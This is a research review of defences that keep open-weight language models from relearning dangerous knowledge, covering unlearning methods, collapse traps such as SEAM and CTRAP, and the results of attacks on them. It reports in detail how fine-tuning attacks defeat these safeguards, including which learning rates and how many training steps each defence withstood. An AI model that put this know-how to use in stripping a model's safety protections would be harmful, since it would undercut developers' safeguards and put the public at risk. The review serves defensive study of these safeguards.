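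Doing more damage didn't prevent recovery. On the list of years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%. After retraining, its accuracy on the forgotten years was still high. In this case at least, the model lost a great deal of useful knowledge but still had the targeted facts in its weights.

Two checks used invented people with random birth years. In the first, a model that had never seen these people reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the fifth group after training on the other four, so learning some birth years taught it almost nothing about the rest. The second check used a model that definitely had hidden knowledge. Training the first half of its layers taught it the birth years, and training the second half taught it to conceal particular people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the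 concealed ones was 35%, and retraining quickly raised this to 83%.

The one exception came when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied the ordinary unlearning methods. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though it stayed high for RMU. In an early version of the data, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the facts came back after unlearning. Once this error was corrected, they mostly didn't. Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than those from pretraining, so researchers who test unlearning on invented facts could overestimate how well it works.

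A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that exposing some would leave the others hidden. A defence might also slow all fine-tuning, in which case the attacker hasn't trained enough yet. Deeb and Roger tried one such defence, RepNoise, and after a wide search over training settings they recovered as much as they could get from the original model. A larger limitation is that the test doesn't cover skills, and many of the abilities that worry developers are more like skills than lists of facts. The test requires facts that are independent of one another, and nobody can split an ability such as programming into 785 unrelated pieces.

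Knowledge may be quick to relearn even when it is absent from the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* proves this with a simple construction. If a model's last layer multiplies a list of useful features by a set of weights, setting those weights to zero makes the model give the same output for every question, so the output contains no information about the answer. But the features are intact, and in the simplest case one training step is enough to reconnect them. A developer who has shown that the knowledge is gone still has to attack the model to find out how hard it is to restore.

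### How much depends on the attacker's settings

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the model breaks. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to choose a learning rate, and people routinely try several.

Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defences at up to five learning rates each. Nine of the defended models were 8-billion-weight models from the Llama 3 family. The main results list the starting model as Llama 3.1, but the appendix lists Llama 3 for one part. Each attack trained the model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, six per step, for at most 510 steps. It stopped early if the model scored above 60% on 255 questions it had not trained on. The counts below are averages over three runs.

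| Defence | How it works | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the fastest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary Llama model | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | Makes text that the model itself links to the subject less likely | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | Pushes activations towards a random target | Over 510 | 23 |
| Representation rerouting | Disrupts the activations behind harmful output | 300 | 23 |
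| RepNoise | Adds noise to those activations | Over 510 | 30 |
| SimNPO | Simplified form of NPO | Over 510 | 30 |
| NPO | Treats forget-set text as a bad answer to avoid | Over 510 | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | NPO, trained to withstand small changes to the weights | Over 510 | 43 |
| Gradient difference | Worsens prediction on the forget set, preserves it on the retain set | Over 510 | 50 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | Over 510 | 66 |
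| Deep Ignorance | Leaves dangerous material out of pretraining | Over 510 | 126 |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that RMU withstood the whole attack, but at the fastest rate it lasted 23 steps, or about 140 questions. None of the ten models collapsed on the way to 60%, so the attacker would have kept a working model each time.

The attacker needed 10 steps against the undefended model and between two and seven times as many against the nine defences on Llama models. These ratios are rough because the steps were counted in tens. Deep Ignorance can't be compared this way because it is a separate model trained from scratch. Its lowest learning rate in the table is also higher than the others' because its unfiltered counterpart learns nothing below that rate. The 60% threshold was demanding. The undefended model scored only 48% before the attack, so reaching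 60% took more than restoring what unlearning had suppressed. An attacker content with the original level could have stopped sooner.

Li and colleagues did not claim such resistance for RMU, so the result does not contradict them. But *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it "the first method robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". Deeb and Roger note that the same paper showed TAR to be vulnerable to a less demanding kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Rosati and colleagues got past TAR with ordinary fine-tuning in 66 steps, and past RepNoise in 30. Rosati was also first author of the 2024 paper that introduced RepNoise, whose title said that it "effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning".

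Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the field, between the thousands or tens of thousands of examples that inventors report and the several hundred steps that outside testers find. The gap may be narrower than it looks because the two figures use different units. At eight examples per step, 300 steps is 2,400 examples, which is within the range inventors report. But tens of thousands of examples would be well over a thousand steps, and Casper and colleagues know of no outside test that supports a claim of that size. The clearest evidence comes from cases like TAR, where outsiders attacked the inventors' own published model.

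Attackers can also vary more than the learning rate. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that a single rewriting of the weights, which took little compute and left every answer unchanged, could reverse which of two models recovered faster. Comparing defences fairly means attacking them all in the same ways. Toolkits such as *TamperBench* (2026), which includes seven defences, make this easier.

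### Following the whole attack

Most tests measure a model before an attack and again at the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed object that this treats a model that stays safe for 400 steps the same as one that fails at step 50, if both finish in the same state. An attacker with a budget of 100 steps would get nothing from the first and everything from the second. Their framework, TamperTest, therefore measures the model every 100 steps and combines two quantities:

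resistance at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other general tests. The two are multiplied at each step of the attack, and the final score is the area under the resulting curve over 500 steps, which amounts to an average over the attack. Because the multiplication happens at each step, a model can't earn a high score by being capable at the start and safe only after it has lost its general capabilities.

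For example, suppose two models both start with a safety score of 0.7 and a capability score of 0.6, which multiply to 0.42. Under attack, each model's safety drops to 0.3, which lowers the product to 0.18. If the drop happens at step 400 for one model and step 50 for the other, their average products over 500 steps are 0.37 and 0.20. Measuring only at the end would give both models 0.18.

Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B got 0.316. Of three defended Llama models, one got 0.321, one got 0.297, and TAR scored lowest of all eleven models, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. TAR's average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Random guessing would get 75% of four-option questions wrong, so a safety of 0.917 means that TAR did much worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Yet Rosati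 and colleagues had extracted a working model from TAR in 66 steps. They trained on questions in the style of the test, while Dahlgren and Muhamed trained mostly on biology texts and conversations, so the choice of training data may explain the difference.

TamperTest also has limits. Its first measurement after the attack begins is at step 100, by which time nine of the ten defences in the comparison above had already failed at their fastest learning rate. It also never varied the learning rate, the setting that mattered most to Rosati and colleagues. The rankings held up when Dahlgren and Muhamed changed the attack data, and the score of the one model they retested barely changed when they used a different number of examples per step, but neither check tested other learning rates. Each test had only 100 questions, too few to separate 0.316 from 0.321.

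### Whom a given cost would stop

A careless user who fine-tunes a model for some harmless purpose may weaken its safeguards without noticing. They usually use whatever settings the instructions suggest and won't search for the learning rate that defeats a defence, so a defence that fails under a determined attack could still help. Rosati and colleagues consider preventing this kind of accident a realistic use for methods that slow training down.

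A novice, by contrast, may follow a guide, see the training fail and give up, so a defence that holds at most learning rates would turn some novices away. But novices don't have to carry out the attack themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Once one capable person publishes a recovered copy, everyone else can download it. To keep the ability from novices, a defence therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to share the result.

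A funded group can hire that person. Rosati and colleagues expect that even the need for a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a state that wants weapons. A funded group might have more trouble getting data than computing power, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that when the knowledge is hidden rather than removed, attackers can supply some of the facts and get others from the model.

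The fourth premise therefore depends on the people in between, who have some training in machine learning, a few hundred dollars and a serious intention to do harm. At the prices Casper and colleagues give, such a person could afford thousands of training steps, while the longest-lasting defence in the comparison by Rosati and colleagues held for 126 steps.

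## When overlapping knowledge rules out precise removal

If an attacker can outlast all of those defences for a few hundred dollars, a developer has little reason to damage a model to slow them down. But some damage may be unavoidable. The second premise of the case for accepting damage is that if a dangerous ability and a useful one depend on the same knowledge, removing the dangerous one also weakens the useful one, however long the removal lasts.

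This section concerns the unplanned overlap that researchers find in ordinary trained models, where text about weapons biology and text about vaccines produce similar activity. This overlap makes it harder for the developer to remove a dangerous capability. In entangled degradation, the developer deliberately adds coupling to make it harder for an attacker to recover the capability. Evidence for overlap is therefore not evidence that coupling works.

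### A lower bound for image generators

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact argument that damage is unavoidable. It covers diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If a developer stops such a model from drawing horses, can it still draw donkeys?

One can picture the model's activations for a prompt as a point in a space with many dimensions. The prompts that produce horses fill one region of this space and the prompts that produce donkeys fill another, and the regions partly overlap. The theorem relates four quantities:

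- κ, the entanglement coefficient, is the share of the target's region that also lies in the regions of other concepts, after widening each region by a small margin. It runs from 0 to 1.
- ε is the level of robust erasure. After the edit, no prompt of any kind produces the target with a probability above ε.
- γ is the preservation error, a limit on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average.
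- L is the smoothness constant. If activations move by a distance d, the probability that the target appears in the picture changes by at most L × d.

Wang and colleagues prove that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

The proof starts with a prompt that always produces a horse. The edit lowers that probability from 1 to at most ε, a drop of at least 1 − ε. By the smoothness assumption, the edit must have moved the prompt's activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. The proof also assumes minimum displacement, meaning that the edit moves every activation in the horse region, including any from donkey prompts, by at least some fixed distance, which the proof takes to be (1 − ε)/L. If at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts land in the horse region, the activations for all prompts for other concepts move by at least κ(1 − ε)/L on average. So whenever κ is above zero, no method can erase the target perfectly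 and leave everything else unchanged.

Wang and colleagues estimated κ from 50 prompts per concept, by counting how many of the target's activations had a neighbouring concept's activation close by. This gave about 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle. Mares alone covered 78% of the horse activations, whereas fortresses, palaces and castle's other neighbours covered only 5% to 12% each. They also estimated L at about 0.174. With ε at 0.05,

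(1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.174 ≈ 5.46

horse: γ ≥ 0.81 × 5.46 ≈ 4.4

castle: γ ≥ 0.27 × 5.46 ≈ 1.5

Erasing horses must therefore disturb other concepts by at least three times the minimum for castles. These numbers are distances between activations and don't measure how much the pictures visibly change. For comparison, six erasure methods moved the activations of horse prompts themselves by roughly 6 to 16.

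### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open-weight image generator, with five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. They prompted each edited model for the target by name, then with hints that didn't name it (such as a jockey at a racetrack), and then for neighbouring concepts. They used an image classifier to score the results. The table gives averages over the five targets for six of the methods.

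| Method | How it works | Named prompts that no longer produce the target | Indirect prompts that still do | Success with neighbours, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| STEREO | Fine-tunes against inputs that bring the target back | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| RECE | Edits weights by formula, then searches for inputs that bring the target back | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
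| SLD | Steers each picture away from the target, leaves weights unchanged | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tunes against attacking prompts | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| UCE | Edits weights by formula | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | Alters the encoded prompt, leaves weights unchanged | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |

STEREO erased the target best when prompts named it, but kept only 18% of the model's success with neighbouring concepts. SEOT kept 85%, but the target reappeared for about a quarter of the indirect prompts. None of the thirteen methods erased more than 90% while keeping more than 80% of the neighbours.

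There was a trade-off among these methods, but robust erasure didn't require losses as heavy as STEREO's. With RECE, which also changes the weights, the target returned slightly less often than with STEREO, and three times as much was kept. Most of the damage a developer sees after using one method could therefore be specific to that method.

The theorem also predicts more damage where κ is higher, and STEREO's results fit. It kept 32% for castle, which has the lowest κ of the five targets, and 2% for dog, which has the highest. Because four of the five are animals, Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, whose κ ranges from 0.37 to 0.83. Average success with neighbours again fell as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%, even though κ more than doubled.

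### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof relies heavily on the minimum-displacement assumption. Smoothness explains why the activations of horse prompts have to move, since those prompts used to produce horses and must now produce something else. But a donkey prompt already produced a donkey, so there is no obvious reason why erasing horses should move its activations, even if they lie among those of horse prompts. Under the assumption, they move anyway, and the proof extends this to activations that are merely nearby. This comes close to assuming that no edit can separate donkey prompts from horse prompts when their activations are similar, which is the point in dispute. Wang and colleagues checked six methods, and all of them moved neighbouring concepts more than unrelated ones. That supports the assumption for existing methods but can't rule out a better method.

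The full proof also assumes that prompts for other concepts land in the overlap at least a share κ of the time. For horse, this would mean that 81% of prompts for everything except horses fall in the horse region. But the experiments' vocabulary includes concepts such as teapots and violins, and only seven of the 64 concepts other than horse count as its neighbours. Even if every prompt for those seven landed in the region, that would be only 11% of the other concepts. After STEREO erased horses, the activations for castles and cars moved by only 2.1 on average, well below the supposed minimum of 4.4. The bound is more plausible as a claim about neighbours alone.

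L sets only an upper limit on how much a given movement can change the picture, so a donkey prompt's activations could move a long way and still produce a perfectly good donkey. The theorem shows that some disturbance of the activations is unavoidable, but the evidence that this disturbance spoils pictures comes from the experiments.

κ also depends on where one measures it. Wang and colleagues used one layer, halfway through the 50 denoising steps. At step 10, castle's κ is 0.77 instead of 0.27, which would raise its minimum from 1.5 to 4.2 if L stayed the same. On SDXL, a later image generator, castle's κ is 0.72. The ranking of concepts by κ is more stable than the values, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on the ranking.

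Finally, robust erasure here means that no prompt brings the target back. The theorem doesn't cover how many steps of fine-tuning it would take to restore the target. A model that resists fine-tuning should resist prompts too, so the minimum damage would also apply to it. But a developer could accept that damage and still see the target return after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

### What carries over to language models

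Wang and colleagues tested only image generators and ordinary objects, so their values of κ and L can't be applied to weapons knowledge in a language model. The general pattern does seem to carry over to language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a model's answers deteriorate most on retained examples whose activations are close to those of the forget set. *DUSK* (2025) reports that almost all unlearning methods substantially degrade knowledge that appears in both the forget set and the retain set, much more than they degrade general ability.

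Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, help to explain this pattern. They compare a simple linear model that unlearns one example by gradient ascent with a model retrained from scratch without that example. They prove that the unlearned model's extra error on another example grows with the square of that example's overlap with the deleted one. A neighbour with an overlap of 0.9 therefore has nine times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.3.

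This comparison matters for the second premise because the retrained model wouldn't have had the extra error. The overlap made damage likely with gradient ascent, but not unavoidable. Dolgova and Stich tested image classifiers, but the same comparison is useful for language models. If a model that never learned the target would still have some piece of neighbouring knowledge, then the unlearning method caused any loss of that knowledge.

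A developer may also be able to reduce overlap before unlearning begins. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each network for biology and directed what the model learned from biology articles into that part. The share of training during which they did this varied between models, from none to all. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model.

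For the same amount of forgetting, two of the three methods did about a quarter as much damage to performance on other text in the models with the most separate biology knowledge as in the model with ordinary training. The third method did about three-quarters as much. The models had only 254 million weights, and the unusual training may have changed more than the overlap in knowledge. Still, the results suggest that developers who plan ahead can avoid some of the damage they would have to accept if they started with a finished model.

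### Facts

Precise removal has the best chance with a single fact, but even then a crude method does a lot of harm. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that making a small Llama model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. They estimated this by comparing the weight changes that unlearning each fact would require, not by counting the model's wrong answers. The figure would be 100% if the two sets of changes pointed in exactly the same direction.

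Much of this overlap seems to come from the form of the sentence. The fact about Paris scored only 4% when Sondej and Yang put it in Portuguese, far less than the fact about Madrid in English. More distant facts in English scored around 8%. Unlearning appears to affect whatever the model uses to complete an English sentence about a capital city much more than what it knows about France.

Sondej and Yang conclude that a developer can filter out the spillover. They used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to find and block the parts of the weight change that would disrupt the model's knowledge of other capitals. Blocking whole rows and columns of weights instead of individual weights cut the ratio of unwanted disruption to intended unlearning from 33% to 5%. Their full unlearning method builds on the same idea. At least for facts like these, a large overlap doesn't rule out fairly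 precise removal.

Filtering doesn't help when a model can work out the deleted fact from facts it keeps, as in the earlier example of A, B and C. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that knows who Camila Flores's husband is and that the same man is Wyatt Ross's father. Under the paper's rules for family relationships, the model can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child, even if it stores the three facts entirely separately.

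Wu and colleagues tested this on an invented family of 100 people, with 400 relationships and 48 rules for drawing conclusions. When they tried to remove a single fact so that nobody could deduce it from the rest, four common methods either failed or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. The unavoidable loss is much smaller, because the developer only has to break each chain of reasoning that leads to the fact. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, so the developer can often choose which facts to lose.

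Real knowledge rarely follows such neat rules, but similar inferences are possible. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning made one language model unsure which architects had created a building in Toronto. Another could still infer the answer because the architects were known for working with the property company that owned the building.

### Skills

Developers seem able to separate some skills from others. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports reducing a model's success on a programming test to zero without sacrificing unrelated skills, using mathematics problems as the retain set. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025), one technique cut performance on the chosen skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10% in most tests. It detects questions that call for the skill and makes the model decline to answer them, so the skill stays in the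 weights. But harmful and harmless programming are harder to separate than programming and mathematics.

Laboratory troubleshooting takes both factual knowledge and skill. Someone whose experiment keeps failing has to think of possible causes, change one thing at a time and interpret the results. Some of the knowledge they need is specific to the organism or material, and a developer might be able to remove it like other facts. The rest is general scientific method, which a student growing harmless yeast also needs.

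A developer could therefore aim to remove the specific knowledge and leave the general method alone. The model would be less useful for work on one dangerous organism, although it might work out some of the missing details. Removing the method would harm everyone who uses the model for laboratory work. We can't tell from the results on capital cities how well the narrower approach would work. Sondej and Yang started their tests on weapons-related knowledge from a set of WMDP questions that left out the skill-based ones.

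The ability to find software flaws is even harder to remove precisely. If a security engineer and an attacker give a model the same code and ask what is wrong with it, the model receives identical input, so it has the same chance of finding the flaw for either of them. Storing the skill more separately would not change this, nor would retraining the model from scratch. The two users differ only in whether they then repair the flaw or exploit it. A developer could try to remove just the ability to write exploits, but defenders also use exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

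When the requests do differ, a model could in principle help with one and not the other. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested this with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless uses of the same concept, most commonly cybersecurity (302 pairs). They fine-tuned models on both halves of the pairs, made them unlearn the harmful halves, and subtracted a score for harmful answers from a score for helpful ones. A perfect result would be 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of four unlearning methods scored 0.31, while a model fine-tuned only on the harmless halves scored 0.62.

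Much of the shortfall therefore came from the unlearning methods, not the concepts. But the comparison model doesn't show that the underlying skills are separable, because it had already gone through ordinary pretraining and may have had harmful abilities it didn't display. The test also excludes catastrophic hazards such as bioterrorism. The easiest concepts to separate also varied between models. Automation was among the easiest for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the hardest for all four on Llama.

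Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to protect harmless uses directly. The method records which directions in a model's activations matter for harmless questions, many closely related to harmful ones, and allows only changes that leave those directions alone. This seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning, because in the last quarter of the layers, about 8% of the dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation across the harmless questions, and the other 92% remained available.

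But having room to change the model wasn't enough to remove the knowledge. The main version of the method made Qwen3.5-4B refuse many more harmful requests, yet the model's score on WMDP's cyber questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. On Granite-4.2-3B, the same version lowered the cyber score from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Granite still agreed to answer 99.8% of the harmless questions, but that measure doesn't assess the quality of the answers.

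Ronchetti found that wherever the cyber score fell substantially, the MMLU score did too. This fits the idea that attack and defence share a skill, but doesn't establish that they do. Most of MMLU has nothing to do with security, so a large fall in the overall score suggests that the method also damaged a lot of knowledge that security doesn't need.

### Forced and chosen damage

A model that had never learned the capital of France could still know the capital of Spain, so a method that removes the first fact and also destroys the second is a poor method. But no training method could produce a model that finds a flaw for defenders but not for attackers who ask exactly the same question. Overlapping knowledge therefore rules out precise removal for some skills, and for facts that follow from other facts, but not for much of the neighbouring knowledge that unlearning methods destroy.

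When harmful and legitimate uses depend on the same skill, the developer must either leave it in the model or remove it for everyone. This overlap is no reason to remove anything else. A developer who also weakens the model's knowledge of chemistry or grammar to slow attackers down is choosing to cause that damage, which is justified only if it makes the dangerous capability harder to recover.

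## Models built to break or to resist training when someone fine-tunes them

If a developer weakens a model's ability in chemistry to slow attackers down, the model becomes less useful to every chemist who uses it. Some researchers have tried to limit this damage by coupling harmful and general abilities, so that the model breaks only when someone trains it towards harm. A more drastic design makes fine-tuning fail for everyone.

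### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* as a last line of defence for weights that get out. The 2023 conference version cites Meta's Llama model, which appeared on file-sharing sites although Meta had given it only to approved users. They wanted to keep the model useful for other tasks but make a harmful task take so many examples or training steps to teach that an attacker would rather train a new model from scratch. This is a higher bar than a relative cost of 1, which means the attacker needs as much data or computing as someone teaching one subject to a model that already knows everything else.

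Their training program repeatedly simulates an attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, measures how well the copy does, and adjusts the original so that the next copy does worse. They tested this on a small model in the style of BERT, an early language model. The harmful task was identifying people's gender, and the useful one was identifying their profession. The method largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender, and it did not harm the model's ability to identify professions. Simpler training without the simulated attacks did little to make the attack harder.

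Despite its name, this design only obstructs one task and isn't meant to destroy the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, think this is why it fails when training is faster or uses more data. (This is not the Wang team that erased horses from image generators.) Wang, Zhu and Wang describe TAR, which lasted 66 steps in the comparison of ten defences, as an improved version of the 2022 method for large language models. Later designs are meant to make the rest of the model fail along with the harmful task.

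### Training a model to collapse

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on harmful examples, though developers' usual unlearning methods were supposed to protect both. After 400 steps, both gave harmful answers about as often as an undefended model. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the models' general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact. They propose making a model lose that ability when someone trains it towards harm.

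They call a model collapsed if it produces the same word, such as "error", whatever it reads. The collapse loss is low when the model gives that word a high probability. During safety training, they minimise

total loss = safety loss at the current weights + λ × collapse loss after one simulated harmful step

At each step, the program calculates how harmful training would move the weights and moves a copy of them that way. It then measures the copy's collapse loss on ordinary conversations and adjusts the real weights so that the copy comes closer to collapse. λ sets how much this counts relative to ordinary safety training. The finished model answers normally, but harmful training should push it towards being able to write only "error".

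On Gemma2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, the attacker used up to 500 harmful examples. With all 500, an automated classifier judged 65.5% of the undefended model's answers harmful, compared with 11.3% of the protected model's. When the attacker hid harmful examples among three times as many harmless ones, the figures were 28.4% and 3.3%. When asked for the worst curse words in the United States, one attacked model began a sentence and then repeated "error" over and over.

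The protected models could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. Across three models, the protected versions averaged 93.7% at judging film reviews, compared with 93.0% for the unprotected versions. Both averaged 40.7% at school mathematics, although one model scored three points lower with protection and another scored three points higher.

These attacks all went through a simulated fine-tuning service, where the company chooses the settings, so they all used the same learning rate. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try several. The trap also depends on how closely the simulated training step resembles real training. In one test, making that step ten times smaller raised the share of harmful answers from 2.2% to 12.2%, and making it five times larger raised it to 10.8%. The main experiments didn't test the attacked models' general knowledge, so it's unclear from them how completely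 a typical model collapsed.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method called self-degraded defence. It fine-tunes the model on about 8,000 harmful requests, each paired with a well-written answer to a different question. For example, a request for help with bullying a child gets a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A program checks that no answer is relevant by accident. An attacker who later trains the model to answer harmful requests has to make these well-written answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues expect the model's general ability to write good answers to decline as well.

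It isn't obvious that general ability should fall, because a model could stop offering biographies to bullies and still write them for everyone else. Chen and colleagues expect it to fall and support this with a proof about a simplified model, but the proof shows only that general ability falls under some conditions. Experiments are needed to determine whether fine-tuning a real language model meets those conditions.

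The chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 46.4% on MMLU without the defence and 47.0% with it. Harmless fine-tuning raised the protected model's score to 49.1%, while malicious fine-tuning lowered it to 29.3%, not far above guessing. In a separate test with 100 harmful examples, 80% of the undefended model's answers received the highest harm score, and none of the protected model's did. Protection was weaker on the pretrained-only version of Llama 2, where the corresponding figures were 43.3% and 18.1%.

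Chen and colleagues don't report the undefended model's MMLU score after the same malicious training, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in MMLU came from the defence, although it looks like the intended collapse. The harm figures also count only the worst answers. Before any attack, the protected chat model had a higher average harm score than the original (2.14 against 1.06), perhaps because it had learned to change the subject where the original refused. Chen and colleagues regard the irrelevant answers as a limitation and offer a variant that announces a refusal first.

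### How SEAM sets harmful training against everything else

Wang and colleagues' method, SEAM, builds the coupling into the way the model learns by acting on gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight that shows how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient, which lowers the loss. SEAM trains the model until the gradients from harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions.

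To a first approximation, one step of harmful training has this effect on the model's loss on harmless text:

change in harmless loss ≈ −(step size × length of harmful gradient × length of harmless gradient × cosine)

The cosine measures how far the two gradients agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Suppose the harmful gradient has length 2, the harmless one has length 1.5, their cosine is −0.8 and the step size is 0.01. Then

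−(0.01 × 2 × 1.5 × −0.8) = +0.024

The step raises the harmless loss by 0.024 and lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 × 2², or 0.04, so the attacker makes progress but the model loses some general ability. If the cosine had been +0.8, the step would have lowered the harmless loss by 0.024.

With the same numbers, a training step on a hospital's harmless notes has the opposite effect, lowering the harmless loss by 0.01 × 1.5², or about 0.023, and raising the harmful loss by 0.024. So in principle, legitimate users can adapt the model without setting off the trap, as long as their data resembles the harmless examples the developer used.

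This arithmetic is reliable only for small steps. The gradients change as the weights move, and the developer has opposed them only around the published weights. An attacker who travels far enough might reach a region where they no longer conflict. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the trap with two other terms:

total loss = unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × cosine

The unlearning loss makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker has to take more steps and does more damage along the way. The refusal loss trains the model to decline harmful requests, which also helps keep its general abilities stable. The numbers α and β set the weight of the last two terms.

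Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, which measure how each gradient changes with every weight. Calculating these takes far too much computing for a model with billions of weights, so SEAM estimates their effect by moving the weights very slightly and comparing the gradients before and after. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error in this estimate. They trained the defence with 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 harmless ones.

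### What SEAM withstood

The defence lowered the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model's average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is the average score from an automated classifier, and general ability is the average score on the four tests.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
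|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 2.5 times the lowest | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 4 times the lowest | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 5 times the lowest | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 10 times the lowest | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model became harmful and kept its abilities, while the SEAM model lost up to half of its general score without becoming harmful. In a sample answer from the second-fastest attack, the SEAM model produced a jumble of short words and punctuation.

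Another experiment helps show that the coupling caused this. Wang and colleagues cut β, the weight on the cosine, to a hundredth of its usual value and repeated the attack at five times the lowest learning rate. Harmfulness rose to 67.5% and general ability stayed at 47.3%. So in this attack the damage did produce the resistance, as the third premise requires. However, a stronger trap lowered the model's general score even before any attack, from 50.9% at the usual β to 46.1% at a hundred times that value.

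Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. None of their eleven main attacks compromised a model, including some that used 10,000 examples, another optimiser or changes to only a small set of weights. They also tested attackers who adapted to the defence by mixing harmful data with harmless data, trying to preserve general ability, adding noise, leaving some layers unchanged, training gently for up to 50,000 steps or trying to reverse the trap. Harmfulness never passed 9.9% in these tests.

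The 9.9% result is just below the threshold, and three other results in the paper exceed it, so those attackers compromised the model by Wang and colleagues' own definition. When the attacker used kinds of harm that the defence had never seen, the gentlest attack produced a harmfulness of 11.7% and left general ability at 49.7%. One attack on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights produced a harmfulness of 17.5% and left general ability at 40.4%. For one attack on the version with 8 billion weights, the figures were 12.6% and 35.5%. SEAM still greatly reduced harmfulness in the two Llama 3 cases, since the undefended models reached about 78%.

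Fine-tuning a collapsed model on 10,000 examples to repair it raised its general score only from 24.5% to 25.8% at best. However, the attacker still has the original file and can start over from it.

SEAM was meant to harm only attackers, but it also made models worse for ordinary users, and the loss was larger on newer models. It lowered the general score of the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 61.5% to 55.2% before anyone attacked it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own SEAM version of a similar model, and its MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 63.0%.

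Legitimate fine-tuning on Llama 2 went better. After training, the protected model scored 94.4% on film reviews and 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues also trained both models on three groups of MMLU subjects, with similar results, but this test is less informative because the undefended model may have learned very little from the training. It scored between 44.7% and 52.8% afterwards, and had scored 45.8% on the whole of MMLU without that training.

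A security team that fine-tunes on attack material is a harder case because its training data may look just like an attacker's. The closest test used 2,000 harmless requests that sounded sensitive. Training on them did not damage the model, which had a general score of 52.4% and refused fewer safe requests than before. But the answers in that training set were also harmless, and a security team may need to train on working exploits.

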